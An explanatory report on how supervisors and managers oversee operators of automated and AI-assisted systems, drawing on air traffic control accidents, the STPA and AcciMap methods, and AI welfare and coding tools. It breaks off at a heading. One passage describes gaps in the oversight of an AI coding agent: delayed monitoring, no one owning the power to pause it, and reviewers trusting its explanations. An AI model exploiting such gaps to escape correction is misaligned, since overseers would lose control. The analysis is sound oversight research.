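# Supervising the operators of automated and AI-assisted systems

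## What does it mean to supervise operators rather than machines?

Many automated systems have people above them at several levels. An operator directs the machine, monitors it or works with its help. A supervisor oversees one or more operators during the work, usually for a shift. A manager sets the staffing, rules, goals and resources for their work. Power stations, rail control centres and air traffic control have versions of this arrangement, and engineers, psychologists, accident investigators and lawyers have studied it. The central difficulty is that a supervisor has to help keep a system safe while someone else operates it.

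In an airport control tower, for example, the automation draws aircraft on a radar display and sounds a conflict alert when two of them are converging. The controllers are the operators. They clear pilots by radio to land or take off and keep aircraft apart, each from a "position" that covers one part of the job. The operations supervisor runs the shift. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs many US towers, and under its *Chapter 2. Administration of Facilities* a supervisor assigns controllers to positions, arranges their breaks, manages the volume of traffic and corrects errors on the spot. The air traffic manager mostly makes decisions before the shift begins, such as the schedule, the local procedures and which controllers may stand in for an absent supervisor.

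In September 2026 the FAA began an $875 million effort to manage the airspace with the help of AI (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*). One AI tool is going to airports around Washington (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, has said that AI will enter the airspace gradually and remain under human oversight (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). Oversight means monitoring work to detect risk and having the power to intervene. But the human could be the controller who uses the tool, the supervisor who watches that controller, or the manager who decided how many people would be on duty. These people would catch different failures, so a promise of human oversight is hard to assess without knowing who will provide it.

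### The operator's job

Engineers call the operator's job *supervisory control*. The term can be confusing here because it makes the operator a "supervisor" of the machine, while in this report a supervisor is always a person placed above human operators. The idea owes most to Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) define it strictly as one or more people setting the starting conditions for a computer, adjusting it from time to time and receiving information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop, meaning that it measures, compares and corrects without waiting for a person. A pilot who selects an altitude on the autopilot is doing supervisory control. The autopilot reads the altitude and moves the control surfaces, and the pilot returns to it only now and then. Sheridan and Hennessy's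 simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a late passenger and presses the door-open button, overriding the automatic closing.

They also allow a broader sense, in which the computer turns raw data into a usable display and need not act on the world. Tower controllers fit this sense better than the strict one, since computers assemble the radar picture and pilots fly the planes.

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the work into five functions. The operator *plans* what the computer should do and when it should stop, *instructs* (or teaches) the computer by putting the plan into a form it can execute, *monitors* the automatic operation while making small adjustments, *intervenes* to take over or start a different task, and *learns* from what happened to plan better. These functions form loops of different lengths. Monitoring and adjusting repeat at very short intervals, an intervention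 sends the operator back to instructing after a longer delay, and learning changes the next plan after the longest delay. The list is more a convenience than a theory. Writing alone in *Automation*, Sheridan lists six functions, with diagnosing problems as a separate one, and doubts that any single model could cover them all. He compares the search for such a model to modelling "management".

### One level up

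Sheridan and Hennessy explain that supervisory control got its name from the likeness between supervising people and dealing with an automated subsystem. A supervisor of people gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and send summaries back up. The analogy should also work in reverse, with the five functions applied to the tower supervisor, and they fit quite well, up to a point.

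| Function | Operator directing a machine | Supervisor overseeing controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decide what to automate and when to stop it | Decide which positions to open and who works them |
| Instruct | Program the plan into the computer | Assign positions and give guidance for the shift |
| Monitor | Watch the automatic operation and adjust settings | Follow the traffic, the radio calls and the controllers' workload |
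| Intervene | Override the automation or take over by hand | Correct a controller, split a position or send in relief |
| Learn | Use experience to plan the next run | Use experience to staff the next busy period |

The table does not show that the person in the right-hand column is running the machine in the left-hand column. The supervisor mostly sees the machine, and changes its behaviour, through the operator. The supervisor also has to judge the state of the traffic and, at the same time, whether the operator still has attention to spare, which no instrument in the tower measures.

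A collision near Washington shows how both judgements can go wrong. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided as the jet approached Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes what the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found about the tower. One controller was working both the airplane and helicopter positions. Enough staff were present to separate the positions, and the operations supervisor was responsible for deciding whether to do so.

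In the 20 minutes before the collision, the controller handled between 7 and 12 aircraft. He told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes beforehand and had thought about asking for a second controller, but a helicopter then left the airspace and he did not ask. The supervisor followed events by looking out of the window and listening to the controller's transmissions on a loudspeaker. The supervisor said afterwards that they had not needed to split the positions in the last hour, because they had only one helicopter at a time. At the earlier peak there had been five helicopters and five airplanes.

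Shortly before the collision, the number of aircraft rose to 12, and the controller was exchanging calls with six of them. He still had to keep track of the other six, but someone listening to him over the loudspeaker would have heard nothing about them. A supervisor who sees the machine through the operator sees only the part of the situation that the operator's behaviour reveals. This supervisor did have other sources of information. The tower's procedures required him to keep up with the traffic, and the NTSB thought he should also have been scanning the sky and the radar display. He did not remember hearing the conflict alert.

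The controller also did not ask for help. An engineer can set the point at which a machine raises an alarm, but a controller decides when to ask for help, and this one would have asked with two more helicopters to handle. According to Homendy, the tower's procedures and training documents gave no guidance on how and when a controller should ask for relief. Wilson (2026) adds in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the supervisor had no tool for assessing risk in real time.

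Supervisors also get tired. This supervisor had been working for more than four hours, including over two in the supervisor's position. A labour agreement limits controllers to about two hours of operational duty without a break, but it does not cover supervisors. The NTSB concluded that his time on duty had probably made him less alert. It inferred this from his hours and from laboratory research on long watches, without measuring his alertness, but the inference seems reasonable.

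Beyond the supervisor's performance, the NTSB also found causes in the FAA's handling of the helicopter routes, the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid one another, and the helicopter crew's failure to do so. It counted the high workload of the combined positions among the causes and concluded that the positions should have been separate at the time, but said only that the helicopter might then have received a more timely and effective warning. The case is good evidence of how a supervisor's understanding of an operator can fail, but weaker evidence that a better understanding would have saved the aircraft.

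### Trust and complacency

An operator who cannot check everything has to trust the system to some extent. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, which can differ from how trustworthy it is. Operators with too little trust waste time checking low-level functions or do the job by hand. The opposite error is *automation complacency*, which means checking an automated system less when it has usually worked well. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that this occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Busy operators have to take attention from some task, and a reliable automated one is the obvious choice, so complacency is not simply laziness.

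Desensitisation and complacency look similar but have different causes. Wilson reports that conflict alerts were common at the Washington tower and that investigators worried about desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alarm because it sounds so often. Complacency comes from a good record. The NTSB also used the word "complacency" of the supervisor, whose job was to watch people. Operators check a reliable machine less, but the experiments on automation do not establish that supervisors likewise check a reliable controller less, because a controller can speak up and a supervisor may reasonably count on that.

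### Authority, responsibility and accountability

People use these three words loosely, and accident reports are much easier to follow with the differences in mind.

*Authority* is the recognised power to take or order an action. In US towers, the supervisor or a stand-in has the final say over which runways are in use, as the FAA (2022) made explicit in a rule change. *Responsibility* is a duty to bring something about or prevent it, such as the controller's duty to keep aircraft apart. (In everyday speech "responsible" can also mean "having caused it" or "to blame", and either meaning is pointed out where it is used.) *Accountability* is the obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge and sanction it. For example, the FAA's *Section 5. Watch Coverage-Flight Service Stations*, which covers the stations that brief pilots, sets no time limit for breaks but states that supervisors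 and managers "will be held accountable" for keeping them to a reasonable length, which leaves someone else to judge later what was reasonable.

The three usually occur together, but not in the case of the controller-in-charge. When at least two controllers are on duty and no supervisor is available, FAA rules require one of them to take charge of the shift. That controller assigns colleagues to positions and corrects their mistakes, with a supervisor's responsibility for the operation and most of a supervisor's authority over the work. But the controller-in-charge may not evaluate or counsel colleagues on their performance, or recommend discipline, so they answer to someone else for their conduct. This is sensible because the same people may swap roles the next day, but it also means that a controller who ignores a correction faces no consequences from the person who made it.

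### Seconds, shifts and months

The three levels also work on different timescales, all of which appear in the Washington collision described in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Soper, 2026). The conflict alert first went off 26 seconds before impact, with the aircraft 1.6 miles apart. The tower had been running the helicopter and airplane positions together for more than five hours. The local rule on combining them had softened over eight years. In 2016 the helicopter position "must be open", in 2023 it "must normally be decombined", and by 2024 the "must" had become "should".

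The difference comes from what each person can change. A controller changes an aircraft's path and has to do it before the aircraft meets another. A supervisor changes who is doing what, for example by splitting a position between two controllers. Splitting a position takes far too long once an alert is sounding, because the second controller has to sit down, take over a frequency and learn where everything is, but it can make the next few hours safer. A manager changes rules, schedules and staffing, and may need months to put a change in place and longer to find out whether it helped. Sheridan and Hennessy conjectured something similar about control hierarchies in general. They suggested that with more levels, the system responds more slowly and each decision at the top affects more of it. They thought loss of control through a wrong decision also became more likely, unless subordinates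 used their own judgement in interpreting broad commands. There are levels above the manager too, and the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen drew the hierarchy up to government.

So the higher levels can rarely rescue an operator in the final seconds, and they have to contribute nearly everything beforehand. They also need records that cover a longer period than anyone in the room is thinking about, but Homendy notes that a June 2024 revision of the tower's procedures dropped the requirement to document why the positions were combined. The investigators could not establish why they were combined that day.

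### When one person holds two roles

Real workplaces don't always divide neatly into three levels. No international standard defines the shift supervisor's role in air traffic control, according to SKYbrary's *The ATC Shift Supervisor* (2022), an article in an online aviation safety reference, so the role varies between countries and even between units in the same country. Some supervisors take on the unit manager's responsibilities at night and on weekends. FAA rules also let supervisors work a control position themselves, preferably when traffic is light.

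That second arrangement undermines supervision because a supervisor who is talking to aircraft has an operator's workload and less attention left for watching the operators. In August 2025 the FAA told facilities, in *Watch Supervision Assignments* (2025), to staff supervision as a standalone post, with no other operational duties, "to the maximum extent possible", and to report the periods when they could not. The notice generally exempted midnight shifts. When a controller works a watch alone, FAA rules make supervision part of that controller's duties, and nobody else is in the room to notice if the controller is overloaded or asleep.

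## How do analysts map the control exercised above the operator?

Even when an operator works a shift alone, managers and regulators have shaped that shift through earlier decisions. If an accident happens, an investigator has to trace those decisions upward and find out what the people who made them knew. Two families of methods help. One, from Jens Rasmussen, traces how decisions at many levels combined to make an accident possible. The other, from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats every level as a controller that needs an accurate picture of what it controls.

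### Rasmussen's levels

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) arranges the people who control a hazard in a stack. The hazardous process, such as a chemical reaction or a ship at sea, is at the bottom, and staff act on it directly. Government passes laws, regulators and industry associations turn the laws into regulations, the company turns those into policy, and management turns the policy into plans for the staff. Reports go up the stack, starting as observations and work logs and later becoming operations reviews, incident reports and accident analyses. People have to use judgement at every stage, because no law or plan covers all the local details.

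The stack has no separate level for shift supervisors, who fall between "staff" and "management", so analysts interested in supervision have to add one.

Rasmussen reached this picture after decades of research at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. His group began by designing control systems for hazardous plants. Accident records then led the group to study operators, then the people who planned the operators' work, managers, and finally lawmakers. Each level already had its own academic discipline, from engineering at the bottom through psychology and management studies to law and political science. Rasmussen found that models from these disciplines helped design tools for individual decision-makers, but that combining them did not explain how the whole system controlled risk.

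He gave several reasons. Researchers at the upper levels usually compared many organisations through surveys and statistics, so they overlooked the particular hazard. Management theory came to treat running a hospital, a factory and a bank as the same profession. After one Scandinavian ferry accident, a marine safety official expressed concern that banks and investors were increasingly operating ships in place of shipping professionals. The levels also affect one another. When engineers made one part of a system safer, people often adapted in ways that cancelled the gain. Technology changes faster than management, which changes faster than legislation, so a rule can be out of date by the time it reaches the people who must follow it.

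Rasmussen therefore wanted "vertical" studies, which follow one type of hazard through all the levels. Their drawback is that a finding about ferries may not carry over to chemical plants, a kind of generalisation for which the horizontal studies were well suited.

### Drawing an AcciMap

Analysts can map this control on one page with an AcciMap, which *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) describes as a cause-and-consequence chart combined with Rasmussen's levels. The analyst lists the people and organisations involved, collects the decisions and conditions that contributed to the accident, and writes each decision or condition on the level where it arose. The analyst then draws an arrow from each factor to the next one it caused or made more likely, until the arrows meet at the accident.

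Rasmussen's own example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987 just after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. His causal diagram sorts the contributing factors by department, from vessel and harbour design to cargo, passengers, scheduling and the running of the ship. To turn it into an AcciMap, an analyst would move the same factors onto levels:

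- **Outside the company:** a shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the berths at Calais and Zeebrugge had their own designs.
- **Company management:** operations managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, issued standing orders and put the crew under time pressure. Passenger managers had allowed excess numbers aboard.
- **Captain and crew:** the captain's planning and the crew's working patterns had encouraged unsafe rules of thumb.
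- **The ship:** it had lost stability, and the crew had changed the docking procedure.

One set of arrows runs from the equipment, the trucks and the passengers to the loss of stability. Another runs from the transfer, the berths and the time pressure to how the crew docked and left port, and the two sets meet at the capsizing.

Rasmussen argued that one person's act could then set off the accident, although people in several departments had helped make it possible. Each was trying to save money or time locally, and whether a choice was dangerous depended on choices that other departments had made. He thought competition pushes whole organisations towards the edge of safe practice in this way. He also warned that an investigator can nearly always find a front-line worker who broke a rule, because nobody follows rules to the letter except in cases such as a work-to-rule strike by civil servants.

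According to HPOG's *Introduction to AcciMap*, a guide for the oil and gas industry, the aim of an AcciMap is to fix the system's deficiencies rather than reprimand individuals. Analysts have used the method to study contaminated drinking water, the SARS outbreak in Toronto and the explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant.

However, an arrow from "time pressure" to "unsafe rules of thumb" doesn't show whether the operations managers could have known about the rules of thumb. *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000) partly addresses this with a map of the shipping industry that marks bad communication between the levels. Shipowners influenced the classification societies, which set standards for ships and check them, and neither group kept legislators properly informed. Captains received too little guidance and had to learn by doing. Leveson's method focuses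 mainly on gaps like these.

### Every level as a controller

In Leveson's accident theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), accidents happen when a system fails to enforce the limits that keep it safe, which is possible even when every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs signalled touchdown. Engineers expected the sensors to also give a false signal when the legs unfolded, but nobody put this in the software's requirements. The sensors and software both worked as designed, but the software treated the false signal as a touchdown and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

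In STAMP, a "controller" is any person, team or machine that directs something else. It takes *control actions* to reach a goal, receives *feedback* about the results, and has a *process model*, which is its picture of the state of whatever it controls. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2014), in *Safety management*, derive much the same list from control theory. Successful control needs a model that predicts what an action will do, a way to observe the system, a way to change it, and a preference between outcomes. Even a conscientious supervisor who lacks any one of these can't reliably control the work.

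Controllers form a hierarchy, here from the manager down to the machine, in which higher controllers have authority over lower ones. Leveson and Thomas stress that control does not guarantee obedience, so the analyst has to allow for people sometimes ignoring orders, occasionally for good reasons.

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, applies the theory before an accident has happened. (A sister method, CAST, works backwards from an accident.) STPA has four steps:

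1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which states of the system (the *hazards*) could lead to them.
2. Draw the hierarchy of controllers, with their actions and feedback.
3. Find the *unsafe control actions*, which are actions that would lead to a hazard in a particular situation.
4. Work out how each one could come about, and how a correct action might still fail to take effect.

In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each control action can be unsafe. The controller may fail to take the action when it is needed, or take it when it is dangerous. The controller may also take it too early, too late or in the wrong order. If the action lasts for some time, the controller may stop it too soon or continue it for too long.

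### A chemical plant

A hypothetical plant has six reactors, each with its own operator. The reaction gives off heat, and if a reactor gets too hot, the reaction speeds up and heats it further. Every five minutes, an AI system recommends a feed rate and a coolant flow, which the operator accepts by pressing a button. One supervisor oversees the six operators during a shift, and a manager sets the weekly output targets.

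Step one is to identify the losses, which here are deaths, injuries and pollution outside the plant. The hazard is a reactor too hot for its cooling system to bring the temperature back down. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that every reactor must stay cool enough for its cooling system to control. If one does not, the plant must detect it and stop the feed before anything escapes.

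**Step two.** The human controllers look like this:

| Controller | Goal | Actions | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Run one reactor on target and within its limits | Accept or reject recommendations, set the controls by hand, stop the feed | Temperature, alarms, the AI's recommendations | The state of the reactor and the quality of the advice |
| Supervisor | Keep all six reactors running safely | Order manual control, move operators, order a shutdown | Output and alarms for each reactor, the share of recommendations accepted, phone calls | Which reactors are stable and which operators are coping |
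| Manager | Meet demand without accidents | Set targets and staffing, approve the AI system for use | Weekly totals of output and shutdowns | How much safety margin the plant has |

The AI system has no row of its own because it has no authority over the operator. Its recommendations are only information until the operator accepts them. But if an operator accepts every recommendation, the AI system is effectively running the reactor, and the diagram becomes misleading. Six of this plant's controllers are part human and part AI. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) develop a set of prompts for using STPA on AI systems, but say that their work does not yet fully cover such controllers.

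The next table illustrates step three. Its first four rows show the four ways that one supervisor action, ordering an operator to run a reactor by hand, can be unsafe. The last two rows cover the manager.

| Unsafe control action | What the controller wrongly believes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| *Not taken:* the supervisor does not order manual control when a faulty temperature sensor is misleading the AI system | The recommendations are sound | The operator has accepted them all, and no feedback shows whether the operator checked them |
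| *Taken when dangerous:* the supervisor orders manual control when the operator is already struggling with a blocked valve | The operator has time to run the reactor by hand | The screen displays each reactor's alarms but not each operator's workload |
| *Too late:* the supervisor orders manual control after the cooling can no longer cope | The reactor is still stable | News of the problem arrives by phone, minutes after it starts |
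| *Stopped too soon:* the supervisor lets the operator go back to the recommendations before a technician has replaced the sensor | The sensor works again | The screen lists the AI system as "available", which only means that it is switched on |
| *Taken when dangerous:* the manager raises the output target while operators are repeatedly stepping in to stop reactors overheating | The plant has safety margin to spare | The weekly report counts shutdowns but not near misses |
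| *Not taken:* the manager does not suspend approval of the AI system after the vendor replaces its model | The new version behaves like the one the plant tested | The vendor sends its update notices to the IT department |

In step four, the analyst turns each row into a story. In the first, the sensor on reactor 4 begins to read ten degrees low. The AI system recommends more feed because the reactor appears cool. The operator has had good advice from the system for months and accepts. No alarm sounds, because the alarm uses the same sensor. The supervisor sees a quiet reactor and an operator who agrees with every recommendation, which is also what the supervisor would see if nothing were wrong. The supervisor can't tell from a 100% acceptance rate whether the operator checks every recommendation or none.

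A supervisor's order can take effect too late even when none of the delays behind it looks negligent on its own. Suppose a reactor takes 12 minutes to go from the first bad setting to the point where cooling can no longer save it. The operator takes five minutes to suspect a problem and spends four more trying to fix it before phoning the supervisor. The supervisor decides in two minutes, and the operator needs another three to take over by hand. The total is 14 minutes, so the order takes effect two minutes too late.

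The plant could let operators switch to manual control without asking. Leveson and Thomas discuss the trade-off in general terms. A clear chain of command shows who is responsible for what, but it is slower and depends on the person in the middle. Letting several people stop a process directly is faster, but each may assume that another will act.

The manager's higher target is also more dangerous than it looks. When operators rescue a reactor, the weekly report shows no shutdown, just as it would after a calm week, so good operators make the plant look safer than it is. The higher target then gives them less time for checking, which makes the unsafe action in the first row of the table more likely. An unsafe action at one level often contributes to unsafe actions at the level below.

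Control can also fail after the supervisor gives the right order. The wrong operator might pick up the phone, or the right one might keep accepting recommendations to meet the target. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, sorts the causes of failure into four classes, according to whether the problem lies in the controller's decision, the feedback, the path that carries the order, or the process that receives it. The classes are useful because each needs a different remedy. For example, more training for the supervisor would not fix a report that leaves out near misses.

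Finally, the analyst turns each unsafe action into a requirement. For example, the supervisor must be able to detect a wrong recommendation without relying on the operator's acceptance of it or on the sensor that the recommendation was based on.

Leveson and Thomas call their four categories "provably complete", which is fair as a matter of logic. But the list of dangers under them can still be incomplete, because someone has to think of each danger, such as the faulty sensor. STPA also gives no probabilities, so the plant can't use it to work out which of the six problems is most likely.

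### What the methods find, and whether analysts agree

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found every scenario that older techniques found and many more, at lower cost. Independent comparisons deserve more weight, because Leveson and Thomas created or teach the method and refer readers to presentations at STPA workshops for details.

Underwood and Waterson applied three methods to a train derailment near Grayrigg in northern England, which killed one passenger in February 2007. The train had run over badly deteriorated points, the movable rails that switch trains between tracks. An inspection due five days earlier should have revealed the damage. The local track section manager did supervisor's inspections despite his title. He had volunteered to combine this one with the routine visual check, partly because staff and track access were limited, but he forgot to inspect the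 points. The omission went unnoticed at a review meeting the next day, and the maintenance records wrongly showed the inspection as complete.

An AcciMap can trace how a 2005 change in the rules on track access led, through the shortage of time and staff, to the decision to combine the two inspections. STAMP is better for showing that once the record was wrong, anyone who relied on it had a false process model of the track, and that the person whose inspection should have been a second check had also taken on the first inspection.

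The third method was an Australian version of the "Swiss cheese" model, which pictures an organisation's defences as slices with holes that occasionally line up. Critics consider this model too simple for modern systems. Underwood and Waterson found that all three methods treated the railway as a whole system. The Swiss cheese version and the AcciMap produced more compact diagrams, while STAMP followed systems theory more closely. Underwood and Waterson concluded that the Swiss cheese model was still usable.

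Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter found larger and significant differences between methods in *Systems-based accident analysis methods*. They used AcciMap, STAMP and HFACS (a checklist of human and organisational failures) to analyse the deaths of six students and their teacher on a gorge walk in New Zealand. They recommended an AcciMap with added categories of failure specific to the field.

Methods differ in the factors they include, and two people using the same method can also disagree. Filho, Jun and Waterson (2018), in *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, compared four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) reports that, in their comparison, analysts who used STAMP shared 65% of their causal factors and analysts who used AcciMap shared 38%. The overlap between the two methods was as low as 8%. Four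 analyses are too few to settle which method is better, but a reader who saw only one of them would have missed much of what the others found.

A larger test followed in the 2023 study. Thirty safety professionals learned AcciMap, a STAMP method (CAST) and a newer method called AcciNet. They used all three to analyze the 2018 collision in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, then repeated the analyses four weeks later. Agreement was weak to moderate with all three methods. Agreement between analysts was significantly higher with CAST, based on ten of the participants, but each person's consistency over time was about the same with every method.

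The test was easier than real analysis because the researchers supplied the contributing factors, and participants only had to classify and connect them. It may also have favoured CAST, because participants placed 17 factors on a ready-made control structure, whereas with AcciMap they had 37 factors and eight levels. An earlier experiment by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, reported in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, compared trained participants with experts and again found only weak to moderate agreement.

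Analysts disagree most about the levels that matter most for supervision. The 2023 study describes an experiment in which three teams drew AcciMaps of the same healthcare case. They identified 15, 31 and 21 causal links, and agreed more about the people and processes at the bottom than about the organisation above them. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019), a review of published analyses, also found that analysts identified more factors at the lower levels, such as equipment, staff and operating processes. Perhaps more goes wrong at those levels, but accident reports also tend to describe the final minutes in much more detail than the manager's earlier decisions. The review's call for better incident reporting fits the second explanation.

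Adding more analysts will uncover more real causes, but according to the 2023 study, unreliable analysts also add false ones. A sensible compromise is to treat a factor as a finding if several analysts identified it independently, and as a lead to check if only one did.

### Applications to AI systems

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to Avola, a tool that a Dutch city uses to help decide who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies written legal rules, a caseworker makes the final decision, and quality staff check whether departures from Avola's recommendations are justified. The official who manages the tool, the aldermen who commissioned it and the city council are above the caseworker and quality staff.

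Eight people from the city, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups took part, and six of them drew on maps of this structure. A legal adviser suggested that caseworkers might hesitate to disagree with Avola if they were short of time and had to justify the disagreement in writing. This resembles the problem with the chemical plant's supervisor. If quality staff review only disagreements, they will miss every case in which a caseworker wrongly agrees.

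The researchers found another gap further up. The city sends each complaint back to the caseworker responsible for the case. If nobody adds up the complaints, a repeated error looks like a series of unrelated ones, and no manager learns that the tool needs fixing. In its own assessment of the tool, the city gave no error rate and stated that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The researchers traced how these failures could happen but did not show that they had. An ombudsman's researcher had a reservation about the whole approach, noting that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

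In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They reconstructed the company from public documents and applied three methods, each of which produced different findings.

Analysts use the first, STECA, to look for gaps in a written plan. They found four control actions that the published safety frameworks describe but assign to no one, including pausing or restricting the AI system. Someone had the authority to expand the system's use, but the documents named no one with the authority to reduce it. Each action may have an internal owner, but outsiders can't tell.

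STPA identified timing problems. A safety team above the engineers can shut down an instance of the agent, but may do so only after the agent has caused harm, because the warning is waiting in a queue or the company's procedure takes too long. The chemical plant's 14 minutes were the same kind of problem. The public sources describe monitoring with a delay of about 30 minutes, which is long compared with how fast an agent can act.

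Analysts use the third method, FRAM, to examine how normal variations in work can combine. At this company, the reviewer who decides whether to accept the agent's code also sees the agent's explanation of it, and tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. The monitoring system's risk score can arrive after the reviewer has decided. Analysts using STECA would miss this because the plan on paper includes both a reviewer and a monitor.

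Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might have drawn the structure differently. They used a language model to suggest some of the scenarios, and had no internal data to check whether any of them occur. To find out, an auditor would need records such as the time between an alert and an intervention, and the amount of AI-written code each reviewer has to handle.

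## Which decisions belong to the operator, the supervisor and the manager?

A map of the levels can show that a decision came too late or that nobody was responsible for it, but not who should have made it. Some decisions clearly belong to one level. Staffing, for example, belongs to the manager. It is less clear who may switch off an AI tool that the whole control room is using, or who may break a rule in an emergency. Researchers have proposed dividing such decisions by time, by information and competence, by matching authority to ability, and by type of oversight.

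### By time

The simplest principle gives fast decisions to the lower levels and slow ones to the higher levels. More exactly, a person can take a decision only if there is enough time for someone to notice the problem, report it, decide and act:

*t*(notice) + *t*(report) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < time available

Moving a decision down a level to the operator helps only if the operator acts promptly. At the hypothetical chemical plant, 12 minutes were available and going through the supervisor took 14. If operators could switch to manual control without asking, one who did so on first suspecting a problem would need eight minutes, five to suspect it and three to take over. One who first spent four minutes trying to fix the fault would need all 12, which is still too long because it leaves no margin.

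The inequality rules out people who are too slow, but doesn't determine which of the others should decide. It also seems to give the operator some decisions with large and lasting effects. For example, an operator may have to shut down a reactor within seconds, and the company can lose days of output as a result. The usual solution is to split the decision. Managers decide in advance, with time to deliberate, which conditions require a shutdown, and the operator decides whether those conditions now hold.

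Elliott Jaques, a Canadian psychoanalyst who studied the Glacier Metal Company in London from the late 1940s, sorted jobs into strata by their *time-span of discretion*. This is the longest period for which people can use their own judgement before their manager can tell whether that judgement has been slightly below standard. The lowest stratum has spans of up to three months, the next up to a year, and the one above that up to two years. Jaques thought managers should be one stratum above the people they manage, because a manager in the same stratum adds little and one much higher loses touch with the work.

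Jaques's time-span measure gives an odd result in a control tower. A controller and a supervisor both finish most of their tasks within the shift, so both may belong to the lowest stratum, and the supervisor would not count as a separate level of management. This is partly right, since a tower supervisor is useful mainly for seeing several positions at once, not for looking further into the future. But time-span doesn't measure how much harm a mistake can do, and a wrong clearance may kill dozens of people even if it is discovered within a minute.

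Jaques's best-known evidence was his report that people whose jobs had the same time-span named similar amounts as fair pay. Later researchers had mixed success in reproducing this. Even if he was right, the finding would not show that dividing decisions by time-span makes work safer.

### By information and competence

Cognitive Work Analysis, a method for studying complex work, grew out of Rasmussen's research at Risø. The Canadian engineer Kim Vicente set it out in a 1999 book. Analysts first study what the work involves, what tasks it creates and what strategies people could use. They then consider *social organisation*, meaning how people and machines could share the work, and finally the skills each person would need.

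In the social organisation stage, the analyst considers each task in each situation where it arises and asks who could do it. Six criteria help to choose among the candidates:

- who is competent to do it
- who has the information, or the means to act
- how much communication the division would require
- whether it spreads the workload
- whether the system could survive one person's mistake
- what regulations demand

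The *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System*, by Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues (2025), describes how Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory, handles problems with its accelerators. Operators in the main control room respond first, diagnosing the problem and trying to restore the beam. If they can't fix it, they consult an expert on that machine, who works with different information about it. The expert need not be the operators' supervisor, so a decision they can't make themselves doesn't always go to someone above them.

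The criteria often conflict. In the Washington tower, someone had to decide whether to separate the helicopter and airplane positions. The controller knew best how busy he was, while the supervisor knew who was free to help. Competence and the regulations favored giving the decision to the supervisor, but the controller had part of the information needed to make it. Controllers could be allowed to insist on a second person, but an overloaded controller may notice the overload late. The supervisor could instead ask at fixed intervals whether one is needed, but this would interrupt a busy controller. Cognitive Work Analysis is good at identifying such choices, but it doesn't weight the criteria, so the analyst still has to choose.

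### By matching authority, ability and responsibility

Instead of dividing the work directly, a manager can check that each person's duties fit their powers. Frank Flemisch, a German researcher on human-machine systems, has long worked on this approach, and Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, relate ability, authority, responsibility and accountability to the control that people have over machines. The central rule is easy to write with sets. Let *R* be the decisions for which a person is responsible, *A* those that they have the authority to make, and *B* those that they are able to make and carry out. Then:

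*R* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *B*

People should be responsible only for decisions they have the authority to make, and they should have that authority only if they have the skill, time, tools and staff to make those decisions well.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed list of what an effective overseer needs. The person must be able to make a real difference to the system or its effects, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. An overseer whose stop button is broken doesn't meet the first condition, even if their job description includes stopping the machine. An overseer can also fail to meet the third through no fault of their own. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the overseer lacks the necessary attention despite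 having the authority and training.

Engineers on HAVEit, a European project on highly automated cars, deliberately accepted that drivers would have more authority than ability in some emergencies. The car braked by itself when the driver could not react in time, but the driver could still override the braking because the law at the time required it.

The Washington supervisor had a similar problem one level up. He had the responsibility and authority to separate the positions, but no tool for assessing risk in real time. Taking away his authority would have satisfied the rule but made the tower less safe. Increasing his ability would have been better, but that was mostly up to people above him. Managers and designers usually fix ability, authority and responsibility before a shift begins, so they often cause the mismatches that appear during it.

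The rule's main weakness is that it reveals a mismatch but not which side to change. A manager could even satisfy it by making nobody responsible for anything. It works better for checking a proposed division of decisions than for finding one.

### By type of oversight

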